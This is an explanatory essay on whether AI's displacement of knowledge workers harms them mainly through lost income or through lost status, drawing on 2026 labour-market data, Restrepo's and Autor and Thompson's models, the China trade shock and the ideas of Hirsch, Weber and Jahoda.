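# Is AI's displacement of knowledge workers a problem of distribution or a loss of status? The two accounts and their policies

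## What displaced knowledge workers stand to lose

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, judgement or text. Knowledge workers include lawyers, programmers, accountants, market researchers, secretaries and customer service agents. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have sold AI systems that can do a growing share of this work. These systems can draft a contract for a lawyer, or go through a company's financial filings for an analyst in minutes. AI has advanced furthest in programming. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. As of late 2026, the strongest systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

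Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the tasks that made it up, to a machine. It happens to a customer-service agent whose employer replaces the team with a chatbot, and also to a programmer who stays on the payroll while an AI system writes the code. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells the case of a software engineer, interviewed by The Guardian under the name Chris, who joined a police department although nobody had laid him off. He told the newspaper that AI had taken much of the thinking and the fun out of coding and that corporate work no longer felt secure.

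Displacement also concerns graduates who cannot find a first job, because most of the measurable change so far has been at the entry level of the labour market. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, who finished an engineering degree at Georgia Tech in May 2026. She estimates that she has sent around 450 applications, which led to about 19 interviews and no offer. It is not known whether AI contributed to this. Chang has not lost a job, so on a strict reading she has not been displaced, and counts of layoffs will not include her.

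### Unemployment, layoffs and new jobs

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US rate was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, and the labour force lost 178,000 people, which makes the unemployment rate look better than it otherwise would. Job growth has averaged a slow 71,000 a month this year. The economist Dean Baker pointed out that, with almost no net immigration, even the past three months' average of 47,000 is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising.

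Layoffs that employers blame on AI are rising from a low base. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, has tracked them since 2023. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May recorded 38,579 that month, against 54,836 in all of 2025. By the end of November the 2026 total had reached 142,393, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Yet in the *Challenger Report* for November, Blumenfeld (2026) counted only 692,510 announced cuts of all kinds in eleven months, down 41 per cent on the year before.

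These attributions require caution. They rest on announcements, and the exchange operator CME Group (2026) warns that the series does not separate cuts due soon from cuts due later. The series also does not single out knowledge workers. Procter & Gamble's November plan, for example, covers its product-supply workforce. An employer may also name AI because it sounds better than weak sales. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing.

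*The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in The Economist in September 2026, estimates that AI has created around one million jobs in the United States, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023. The estimate is the sum of two figures. Five industries that build and equip data centres had gained about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had gained about 730,000 more than they would have by keeping pace with professional employment as a whole.

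The method counts job gains more loosely than losses. It attributes every job above trend to AI, although The Economist concedes that grid upgrades and other factory building explain some of them. It counts a loss only if an employer announced it and named AI as the reason, so it misses the job of a secretary who retires and isn't replaced. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* instead found a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and an extra 0.1 percentage point on the unemployment rate. Neither figure is large in a country where employers lay off or fire about 1.7 million workers in a typical month.

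Net employment figures also don't show who gains and who loses. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10 per cent among US customer-service workers and by roughly 15 per cent among secretaries and administrative assistants. Paralegal employment, which many forecasters had expected to fall early, grew by about 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Data centres are short of electricians and pay them well, but a 50-year-old secretary is unlikely to become one.

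### The missing hires

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people whom firms did not hire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The study estimates white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, some 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. Since April 2023 the economy has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs and gained 4.4 million of other kinds. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." They add that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

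Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to identifying which workers are missing from payrolls. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a rating of how far AI could take over an occupation's tasks. After November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so employment has not collapsed overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers arose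 mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and the adjustment did not come through base pay. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright instead of to help with it.

Remote work and interest rates are the main alternatives to AI as explanations for this. Some economists find that postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, which fits the rise in interest rates better; Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* summarises their work. Lambert and Schindler, whose results appear in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), argue from postings and hires in four countries that remote work is the better explanation, since juniors cost more to train at a distance. In their data, whether a job can be done remotely and whether AI can do it correlate at 0.7, so the two effects are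 hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains after controlling for remote work. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and that national surveys show a milder version. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to estimate a causal effect.

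Using the government's household survey, Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers and found no significant rise in unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but have stopped looking, or have yet to start, raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not jump in 2026 either. The economics blog Noahpinion also reports that Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire, including at entry level. However, firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, which weakens that evidence.

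The payroll and household results can both be true. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but serves coffee instead is missing from the exposed occupation and still counts as employed. If many young people are in that position, the unemployment rate will not show what they have lost. Competition from experienced workers makes this more likely. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the jobs site Indeed for May 2026, in which entry-level postings were down 7.5 per cent on the year and senior postings were up 14.7 per cent. In the same data, the largest group of applicants for entry-level posts, 30 per cent, had ten or more years of experience.

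### Fear ahead of the figures

Fear of losing work has spread before the job losses that would justify it. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported in May that Americans' optimism about their long-term employment prospects was the lowest ever polled. SmarterArticles describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90 per cent reported that AI had no effect on their own firm's employment over three years, and on average they expected it to cut their headcount by 0.7 per cent. In a separate survey of over 3,000 white-collar professionals in North America, more than 60 per cent said they would consider a skilled trade for stability. Considering a trade takes little commitment, and nobody knows how many have taken one up.

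Some of those who did leave talk about more than security. Jim O'Quinn, a Canadian graphic designer who became a personal trainer in 2023, said he had seen AI "absolutely devaluing what I brought to the table". He could as easily have meant his skill as his fees, and the two losses call for different remedies.

### What a job gives

Besides pay, a job gives people daily structure, companionship, purpose, an identity and a rank among other people. Economists call these non-pay benefits amenities. When surveyed about why they value their work, people cite both pay and amenities.

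Lost wages can lower the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Suppose a law firm spends a million dollars a year on paralegals, then replaces them with software that does the same work for 200,000. The clients get the same service and the firm earns the same fees, but 800,000 dollars that used to be wages is now profit for the partners. If the paralegals find no comparable work, the labour share has fallen although the country is no poorer. Workers can also lose pay without losing their jobs, as in the scenario that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson describe, in which expertise loses its market value.

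The law firm's accounts don't record the non-pay benefits the paralegals lost, such as their colleagues, their reputation for catching errors and their answer to the question of what they do for a living. A government could in principle tax the 800,000 dollars and send it back to them, but it can't restore their lost purpose this way because those benefits didn't pass to anyone else.

### An old pair of worries

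Economists had separated these losses before the current AI systems existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), the University of Michigan economist Betsey Stevenson began with a 2017 poll that asked 41 leading US economists whether robots and AI were likely to bring benefits large enough to compensate badly affected workers for their lost wages. Nobody disagreed, and 10 per cent were uncertain. Stevenson concluded that the open question about income was whether the winners would actually pay. She was not encouraged by the record since 1980, over which the top 1 per cent's share of income had risen from around 10 per cent to nearly 20 per cent, while the bottom half's had fallen from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

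Stevenson also found a concern that work matters apart from what it earns. One of the polled economists, Robert Hall, said, "Those not in the labor force are unhappy and inclined to opioids." Stevenson did not accept that life without a job must be bad. Rich countries have largely ended child labour and lengthened retirement, and most people count both as progress, though both depend on somebody else's income. She worried about people in mid-career, who mourn what they have lost and resent progress that lowers their standing. She wrote that the loss of income "should be easier to solve than the loss of status", but offered no evidence for that ranking. Her lasting contribution was to ask separately whether people can find a stable and fair distribution of income and whether they can find fulfilling ways to spend their time, since the answers can differ.

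Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, traced two fears through two centuries. The one economists know best is about income. David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, admitting that he had been wrong and that the income of landlords and capitalists could grow while that of labourers shrank. The other fear concerns monotony, identity, independence and the meaning of life, and Shiller found it even where no machine was involved. In 1785 a Connecticut newspaper printed the reflections of a farmer who had once thought of selling his farm. When he pictured himself without it, he "began to fear lest there would be no room for me". The worry had reached knowledge workers by 1966, when Herbert Simon wrote that machines might completely automate the jobs of physicians, corporate presidents and college professors.

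Shiller's evidence consists of stories, which show that the fear of degraded work is old and recurrent but not how much harm degraded work does. People also feared mass unemployment from machines in the 1930s and again in the 1960s, and it did not follow the second alarm. His sharper point is about how economists usually model a person's wellbeing, as a function that rises with consumption and falls with labour. In that model, someone who loses their job but keeps the income must be better off, because they work fewer hours. The model leaves out any non-monetary harm from losing work, however large, unless economists change the function.

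### The two accounts

On the distribution account, displacement harms workers mainly through lost income, wealth and security, and sharing the gains would repair that harm. On the status account, displacement also takes away standing, identity or the sense of being needed, which income alone does not restore. A person may hold both views, believing that most of the harm is financial but that some would remain after compensation.

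## The argument that the problem is who gets the money

People who hold the distribution account rely on four premises:

1. What people fear in displacement is losing their livelihood.
2. AI raises output, so the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off.
3. Employers never paid anyone for being beyond the reach of machines. Weavers and clerks lost their work without much talk of human specialness, the idea that people matter partly because they can do things nothing else can. Professionals raised it when their own turn came.
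4. Standing follows pay and security, so restoring these restores standing.

If all four are true, money can repair the harm, and the remaining dispute is over who should pay. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. If only the second is false, there is too little money to share. If only the fourth is false, a government could replace all the money people lost, and many of them would still have lost something else.

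### Fear of losing a livelihood

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a much-quoted case for the first premise on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2021, saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". In the passage, reproduced on the blog kottke.org in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he explains that companies lay people off to cut costs and that nothing in the technology requires this. He then imagines the same technology in a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone, perhaps free college and some version of a basic income. He thinks people there would worry about a new technology "much, much less than we do now".

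The thought experiment keeps the machine the same and changes what happens to a person who loses a job to it. If the fear mostly goes away, the machine was not its main source. Nobody has run the experiment, so it is a prediction that the fear would mostly go away. The prediction is modest, because Chiang expects that people in a secure society could judge technology on its merits, not that all technology would become harmless.

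The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, shares the diagnosis. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) quotes his forecast that rich people will use AI to replace workers and that most people will become poorer. "That's not AI's fault," he says, "that is the capitalist system."

Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, start from Chiang's remark and ask whose fears he means. They divide people into those who live off what they own and those who work for them, and argue that the same machine looks different to each group. In their example, an oil well used as a tool can extract oil, but one held as capital has to, because shareholders will replace even a kind chief executive who passes up the profit. Knowledge workers are in an awkward position. Blix and Glimmer mention the AI researcher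 who wonders whether they will lose their job for talking openly about risks. Expertise gives this researcher a good income and some power, but the drive for profit still threatens them. The book interprets stories and speeches to explain why fears might differ by class, but it has no survey to show that they do.

Chiang's Denmark removes the poverty that follows job loss but not the job loss itself. A Danish translator whose work a machine now does could still pay her rent and see a doctor, but the thought experiment doesn't address whether she would mind losing the work. Some people mind the change before they have lost any pay. Chris, the software engineer who became a police officer, complained about what AI had done to the work itself as well as about insecurity.

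More people may lose jobs they love. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs estimated in 2013 to be easiest to automate were the ones people found least satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers, therapists and senior executives are among the exposed. Exposed workers may not be displaced, and the satisfaction scores come from only two survey questions. Still, someone who loses a job they loved loses more than someone who loses an equally paid job they hated.

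Chiang could reply that employers chose to use AI this way. Chris's company could have given AI the tedious work and left him the interesting part. That is a good answer to anyone who blames the technology, but it changes the complaint from who gets the money to who decides how people work. A monthly cheque would have given Chris no say in that. His case fits Chiang's claim about capitalism better than it fits the distribution account.

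### Two pictures of future wages

Suppose AI does raise output. How much compensation workers need then depends on what happens to wages, and economists disagree about that.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives the more reassuring picture. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

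In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work stays with humans, because compute has more valuable uses elsewhere. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce everything human workers do, and A is the output per unit of compute. People now add to production the way extra chips would.

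A worker's wage is therefore the value of the compute that the worker saves. If reproducing an hour of a lawyer's most demanding work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit yields two dollars of output, the lawyer earns 100 dollars an hour. If the number of data centres then doubles, the economy becomes much larger but the lawyer still earns 100 dollars. The labour share is H divided by Q + H, where Q is the stock of compute and H is the compute needed to reproduce all human work. If H stays at 1 while Q grows from 1 to 99, the share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent without any wage falling, and it approaches zero as Q keeps growing. Pay for supplementary work also cannot rise above the cost of the compute that could replace it, because firms would then automate the work.

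Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as they did before, they could earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy no such move can raise output, so the group must already be producing, and earning, at least as much where it is.

The proof covers workers as a group, and individuals can do much worse. If compute is what limits automation, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each method as soon as it works, and wages change abruptly. Once machines can do the last task that a skill was good for, pay for that skill drops at once to the cost of the compute that does the same work.

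Neil Thompson of MIT and two co-authors, who discussed the paper at the conference where Restrepo presented it, doubt even the result for workers as a group. Their *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) calls the benefit to workers "much less assured". Rare earth minerals and other inputs may stay scarce, and Restrepo concedes that his zone without AGI would then have to compete for them. His comparison also begins in an economy with no automation, whereas real workers start from one that is already partly automated. And the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they produce. The first two objections limit what the proof covers, while the third would invalidate it, because the proof assumes competitive wages.

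In the second picture, expertise loses its market value. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two American occupations that seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent. Software took over the accounting clerks' simple tasks, so the job became harder and fewer people qualified for it. It took over the inventory clerks' difficult tasks, tracking and pricing, so almost anyone could do the job.

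By the same reasoning, they expect AI to raise senior programmers' pay, because it removes their routine work. For juniors, writing basic code was the expert part of the job, so Autor and Thompson expect lower starting pay and perhaps more people in the job. But the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied so far show fewer juniors in exposed jobs and little change in base pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that losing tasks also reduces demand for workers, and at present that effect seems to be stronger.

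They describe two futures. In one, new kinds of expertise appear that nobody can yet imagine, and the difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other, machines do everything better and more cheaply, human labour stops being scarce, and most people have nothing to sell. They do not expect the second future any time soon, but compensation matters most there.

### How much compensation?

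In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. This split is realistic, since Autor and Thompson put labour's share in industrialised countries at roughly 60 per cent. If AI doubles output to 200 and labour's share falls to 20 per cent, workers receive 40 and owners 160.

| | Workers | Owners | Part of capital income transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, output 100 | 60 | 40 | none |
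| After AI, output 200, no transfer | 40 | 160 | none |
| Workers made whole | 60 | 140 | 20, or 12.5% |
| 60% share restored | 120 | 80 | 80, or 50% |

Restoring workers' original income requires transferring 20 from owners, an eighth of capital income, and leaves owners with three and a half times what they had before. Restoring workers' 60 per cent share of income requires transferring 80, half of capital income, and leaves both owners and workers with twice what they had before.

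The example is harsher than Restrepo's model, in which total wages could not fall below 60. At an output of 200, the labour share would then be at least 30 per cent, and workers as a group would need no compensation. The labour share in the example also falls by 40 percentage points, far more than any fall on record. Autor has said that the American labour share has dropped by about eight points from above 60 per cent, and that another 20 would be "pretty seismic".

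It leaves out two complications. First, not all workers lose. A fall of 20 could combine losses of 30 for some workers with gains of 10 for others, perhaps electricians. Fully compensating the losers out of capital income would then take 30, nearly 19 per cent of it. Second, many workers own some capital, for instance through a pension, so part of the 160 is already theirs, though for a lot of people that part is small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports the view of Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets.

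Anyone who defends the distribution account has to choose between the two targets. Repairing the harm takes 20 if the harm is that people are poorer than they were, and 80 if it is that the gains went to someone else.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson would not see the need for the larger sum. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* responds to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that once machines can replace labour, nearly everything will end up with whoever was richest at the time unless there is a steep global tax on capital. Thompson asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone's material desires were met. He thinks people's real complaint comes from comparing themselves with others. If he is right, defenders of the distribution account who insist on the larger sum are worrying about status, which is the other account's explanation of the problem.

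Shares also matter, apart from any comparison with others, because some goods are in fixed supply. Autor and Thompson point out that beachfront property would stay scarce however good the machines became. How much of such a good a household can buy depends on its share of total income. In the example, workers who have been made whole hold 60 out of 200, down from 60 out of 100, so they will be outbid more often for houses in good places. The smaller payment can therefore leave them worse off even if they envy no one.

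### Whether anyone pays

One objection to the second premise is that people who could have been compensated rarely were. The best-documented recent case is the China trade shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing in the early 2000s. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) attribute the loss of 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to the shock. That is modest for the whole country, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns.

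Economists' models indicate that the United States as a whole gained slightly from this trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that even with generous estimates of how much goods prices fell, a substantial share of local areas ended up with lower real incomes. Government transfers to those areas rose but offset the losses "only minimally". Most of the increase came through Social Security and Medicare, which were not designed to compensate people for losses from trade.

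The places eventually recovered, and by 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the number lost. But those jobs went mostly to different people from those who had lost out, and disproportionately to people who were young, female, Hispanic or foreign-born. About two-thirds of the job growth between 2000 and 2019 was in the lowest-paid third of work. Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower-growing pay, and others left the labour force. By 2019 those who had started in the top third of earners had roughly caught up, but employment had fallen sharply among those who had started in the bottom third.

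Young people not entering the industry accounted for 56 per cent of the long decline in manufacturing jobs, and something similar is happening to knowledge workers now. A scheme that pays only people who lose a job would have excluded those young people, and it would also exclude a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst.

The United States had such a scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid mainly for retraining. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the programme has been unable to accept new workers since 1 July 2022. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that the department was not allowed to investigate. Rep. Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) is a bill to revive the programme. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*,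 Autor told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "our political system has learned nothing" from the trade shock.

A defender of the distribution account can take all this as support. If losers suffered because they went uncompensated, governments were at fault, and a different one could do better. AI might also leave far more to share than trade with China did. But the people who would have to demand the money may be less able to get it. Workers whose labour earns 60 per cent of national income can threaten to strike, but if that share fell to 20 per cent they would have less to withhold and would depend more on their votes and on whoever controls the source of the transfers. Autor doubts that taxing a few rich people and redistributing the proceeds would work for long, and says it has not tended to in the past.

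### Weavers, clerks and lawyers

Autor and Thompson argue that employers have paid for expertise that few people have. A cobbler, for example, earned a living because most people could not make shoes, whether or not a machine might one day make them. Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in descriptions of each job's tasks. One standard deviation more expertise was associated with wages 16 to 31 per cent higher, even after they allowed for education. They also reject as false the common claim that AI is different because it takes over uniquely human abilities. Sewing clothes was uniquely human until there were sewing machines, and chainsaws and pocket calculators have long outperformed people at the tasks they were built for.

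Employers were still paying indirectly for what machines couldn't do, because machines' inability to do the work helped keep the skill scarce. In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn more than the compute cost of the work only until someone automates the last task the worker's skill is good for. The third premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, that employers paid for scarcity and didn't particularly care whether a human supplied it.

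A more serious objection is that earlier generations could move into other work. The weaver's grandchildren could become clerks, and the clerk's children could become analysts, because there was always thinking that machines could not do. Mounk calls this thinking a "mental reservoir". Programmers used to need explicit rules for anything they automated, and people cannot state the rules for much of what they know, such as how to make a persuasive argument. AI learns from examples instead. If it can learn everything in the reservoir, lawyers are not special pleading when they say that something new is happening.

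Autor and Thompson answer that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They also concede that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value. During the Industrial Revolution, new machines brought a surge in productivity, but working-class living standards took five decades, about the length of a working life, to start rising.

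The jibe that professionals discovered human dignity only when their own was at stake is also a little unfair to both weavers and lawyers. Artisans spent decades mastering trades that other people revered, and Shiller's history of two centuries of anxiety about machines is full of worries about identity and independence. Those worries are closer to a wish to be useful than to a belief in being irreplaceable, so the talk of human specialness may be new. But who complained first doesn't affect whether the complaint is true. The history does support a demand for consistency. If society owes lawyers something for their lost standing, it owed the same to weavers and clerks.

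### Does standing follow pay?

Evidence from American manufacturing gives the fourth premise some support. Autor and colleagues report that in 2000, 43 per cent of manufacturing workers without a college degree were in the top third of all earners, compared with 23 per cent of workers without a degree in other jobs. Good wages and steady hours let manufacturing workers support a family and gave them standing in their town. When the jobs disappeared, they lost both the pay and the standing, so it is reasonable to think that the standing had depended on the pay.

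Autor cites Chiang with approval, but he does not think money alone would have restored what workers lost. "You cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check," he told Mounk. He believes people would much rather have unions and minimum wages, which make their jobs pay well, than compensation for losing those jobs. He also cites his colleague Amy Finkelstein's finding that manufacturing job losses in this period were associated with extra deaths among non-elderly men, while other job losses were not.

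Supporters of the distribution account reply that hardly any of these workers received adequate compensation, so their experience cannot show that compensation fails. Finkelstein's result is also consistent with either account, because the manufacturing jobs paid better than the alternatives and were more central to how the men saw themselves.

Autor's point about preferences is harder to answer. If a worker would rather earn 1,000 dollars than receive 1,000 dollars as compensation for losing the chance to earn it, then standing depends on the source of the money as well as the amount. A person's class, meaning what they own and earn, can then not match their status, meaning how others rank them. Autor and Thompson see this in American politics, where lawmakers treat people with jobs as contributors and impose punitive conditions on working-age adults without them. A defender of the distribution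 account might answer that this is a reason to give people shares in the machines, since owners aren't asking anyone for help.

Retired people are the other counterexample. They live without wages and, as O'Neill and colleagues note, find an identity in family, learning and their communities. Their standing doesn't depend on current work, but it may depend on past work, since most people think pensioners have earned their pensions. A 24-year-old who has never found a job can't claim to have earned an income in that way. O'Neill and colleagues themselves worry that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum".

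In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, yet if half of them stopped working, the economy would hardly be affected. He ends his paper by saying that work used to give people the sense that others would miss them, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

He is describing the workforce as a whole, however, and few people have ever measured their importance that way. If one accountant in Ohio stopped working today, the American economy would not measurably change, but her clients and the colleague at the next desk would notice. In Restrepo's world, a therapist's patients could miss her as much as they would today, if they still chose to see a human therapist.

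## The argument that status is lost, and what status means

When people say that a displaced worker loses status, they may mean any of several losses, including not being missed. Suppose a law firm replaces one of its lawyers with software. Her neighbours may think less of her. She may be sad that a machine can do what she had believed only people could. Her clients may stop needing her, and other people may stop treating her as someone who contributes. These losses affect different people, and money helps more with some losses than with others.

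| Loss | Who loses | Whether anyone gains | Whether money could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational status (rank because of one's job) | People in occupations that fall | People who move up past them | Partly, since people also rank each other by income |
| Human specialness (doing what nothing else can) | Anyone who cared about it, in any job | No person | No |
| Being needed | People whose clients or colleagues turn to a machine | Clients, who become more independent | Only indirectly, by paying for other work that someone needs |
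| Recognition (counting as a contributor) | People whom others stop seeing as contributors | Nobody has to | Disputed |

### Rank has winners

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of a positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The value of such a good depends on having more of it than others, so not everyone can gain at once. Hirsch observed that when everybody in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Economic growth can't give everyone a top job the way it can give everyone more clothes.

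Rank is positional. Suppose a country has ten occupations, everyone agrees on their order, and lawyers come second. AI makes legal advice cheap, and lawyers fall to sixth. The occupations ranked third to sixth each move up one place, so their combined gains equal the lawyers' loss of four places. A lawyer who wants her old rank back is asking for those four occupations to move back down, so her complaint is about distribution even if no money changes hands.

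When one person falls in a status ranking, others gain the same total number of places, but their gain in happiness may not equal that person's loss. Someone who trained for years to be second may lose more happiness by falling to sixth than four others gain in total by moving up one place each. The people who rise may not be nurses or electricians. If the savings from cheap legal advice go to the owners of AI companies, people who were already near the top will move further ahead.

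The distinction between class and status comes from the sociologist Max Weber. *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, defines a class as people who have similar chances in the market because of what they own or can sell. Their status is the honour that others grant them, and it shows in their way of life, such as whom they marry and what work they think is beneath them. A newly rich manufacturer may have the same class position as an old landed family and still wait years to be invited to its house.

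Weber thought that property nearly always brings honour in the long run. That supports the distribution account's premise that standing follows pay, but the process may take longer than a 55-year-old accountant has. He also argued that status groups protect their honour by shutting others out, as professions do when they insist on certificates. Technical and economic upheaval, in his view, weakens ranking by honour and makes market position matter more. Lawyers have long had both honour and a strong market position. AI threatens their market position first, and their honour may outlast it for a while, as it did for aristocrats who ran out of money.

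Hybrid Horizons' *The Thinking Class* is an essay by a knowledge worker who suspects that much of the distress about AI comes from losing status. The author distinguishes "prestige thinking", the abstract, credentialled kind found in reports and strategy papers, from the judgement of a nurse deciding how urgent a confusing case is. AI makes prestige thinking cheap, and the author suggests that its fall "may be a correction" of one class's inflated self-regard. The author claims to believe about 60 per cent of this, but refuses to accept that thinking matters only when someone pays for it.

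This is hard to answer as an argument about rank, because a consultant has no special right to stand above a nurse. But making slide decks cheap with AI does not by itself raise the nurse's pay or the respect people show her, so she may rise in rank while her working life stays the same.

### Specialness has none

When a machine becomes better than every person at a task, no person moves up in the ranking. If the machine is ranked too, every person drops a place. Hirsch's arithmetic, in which each loss is someone else's gain, therefore no longer applies.

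Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes his fellow mathematician Mohammad Ghomi, who was reminded by recent events of a story by the poet Rumi. A destitute bedouin finds a puddle of rainwater in the desert, thinks it precious and takes a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad. The caliph has the jug filled with gold coins and orders that the man be shown the Tigris, which flows behind the palace, on his way home. The bedouin stares at the river in astonishment, and in some versions he throws the jug into it.

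He has received far more than his water was worth, so his income can't be the problem. At the river he lost a belief about his gift, and more gold would not bring it back. A defender of the distribution account could reply that the belief was already false when he set out, and that he is going home rich. Water is also still scarce in the desert, and the people there need someone to find it.

The reply shows how little anyone could do about this loss. To restore human specialness, a government would have to keep machines from doing the task, and even then people would know that a machine could do it. It is also unclear who would owe the compensation, since nobody now has what the bedouin lost. The same people may gain something else from the machine, such as a cure or a proof. That may be worth more to them than the belief was, but it is a different kind of benefit.

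### Being needed, and what jobs do besides pay

A person is needed when someone else would be worse off without what they do. Being needed is not positional, because two neighbours can need each other without making anyone else less needed. But everyone can become less needed at once. When software answers a client's legal question, the client no longer needs the lawyer, and sending her money does not change that. Someone could pay her to do other work that people need, such as visiting the housebound, but the visits would restore her sense of being needed, not the pay.

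Even before a machine took over any of their work, some knowledge workers doubted that anyone needed them. Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes a commuter who spent half an hour on a call about profit margins, then began knitting a hat for his niece because he wanted "to do something". Horwath, who runs AI operations at a technology company, reports that well-paid colleagues talk of goat farms and surf schools, and he thinks their doubts are existential as well as economic. His evidence is anecdotal, and the people he describes still have their jobs. If they are right that their work is pointless, they would lose their salary and colleagues when displaced, but they would not lose the knowledge that they were useful, because they never had it.

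The social psychologist Marie Jahoda developed the best-known theory of what jobs provide besides pay. It grew out of her study with colleagues of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) summarises the findings. By 1932 three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. People had more time to read and go to meetings, yet they borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties. Men without work walked more slowly in the street.

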